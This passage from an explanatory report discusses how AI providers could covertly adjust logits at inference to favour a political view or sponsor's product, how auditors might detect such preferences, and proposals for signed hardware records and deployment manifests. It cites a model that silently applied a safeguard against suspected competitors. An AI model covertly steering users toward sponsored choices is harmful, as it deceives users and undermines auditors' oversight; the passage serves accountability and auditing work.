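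The law does little to make these safeguards uniform. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Ansari compared three threshold regimes, from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, and found that none imposes obligations based on inference. The US regime is no longer in force.

### Telling trained behaviour from imposed behaviour

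A provider can also use the same techniques for purposes its users would not choose. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) considers a provider that secretly adjusts the logits to favour a political view or a sponsor's product. The model would still mention the alternatives, but less often.

An outsider who sees only the responses can't tell whether such a preference came from training or from an adjustment at inference. Suppose one chatbot's training leads it to recommend brand A in 70% of responses and brand B in 30%. Another chatbot's training gives the brands equal probability, but its provider adds 0.85 to the logit for A whenever the model is about to name a brand, which produces the same 70–30 split. Camargo proves that adjusting the logits can turn one model's probabilities into any other set, provided the new set gives no probability to tokens that the original model rules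 out.

Tests can still detect that a preference exists. An auditor could ask the service to compare A with B, then B with A, and repeat both questions in different words and languages and from different accounts. If A keeps winning without good reason, the service favours it. The cause could be the training data, the system prompt, retrieved documents, activation steering or the sampling settings.

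Finding the cause requires more access. If the weights are public, an auditor can run the model without the provider's additions and compare the probabilities. Repeatable arithmetic, such as Vosti provides, would make this comparison more precise by removing mismatches that come only from rounding. To find which addition caused a difference, the auditor would still have to add the components back one at a time.

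For closed models, Camargo proposes that providers run them on secure hardware that can issue a signed record of what it executed. The record would include the time and digital fingerprints of the weights, the steering rules, the sampling settings and the serving software. A tamper-evident log would record any changes. According to Ansari, the hardware already exists, but none of the four providers offers this kind of proof through its model interface. The signed record would prove only that the declared rules were in use, so people would still have to judge whether the rules were fair.

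Camargo has no evidence that major providers secretly steer their models for political or commercial reasons. But Claude Fable 5's silent safeguard against suspected competitors shows that a provider can change its service's behaviour without telling the people affected.

The legal position is unclear. The EU AI Act bans some manipulative techniques, but only when the distortion of behaviour and the harm meet specific conditions. American guidance on endorsements calls for disclosing commercial relationships that could affect how consumers interpret a recommendation. Camargo suggests applying the same principle to chatbots, so that users can tell sponsored influence from the model's ordinary recommendations.

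Disclosure would also help with safety testing. Camargo suggests a deployment manifest, a list of fingerprints for every component that affects a response. A provider could keep the components secret while letting auditors check whether any had changed since a test. If one had, the auditors would know that the limit from 3,000 clean runs no longer applied.
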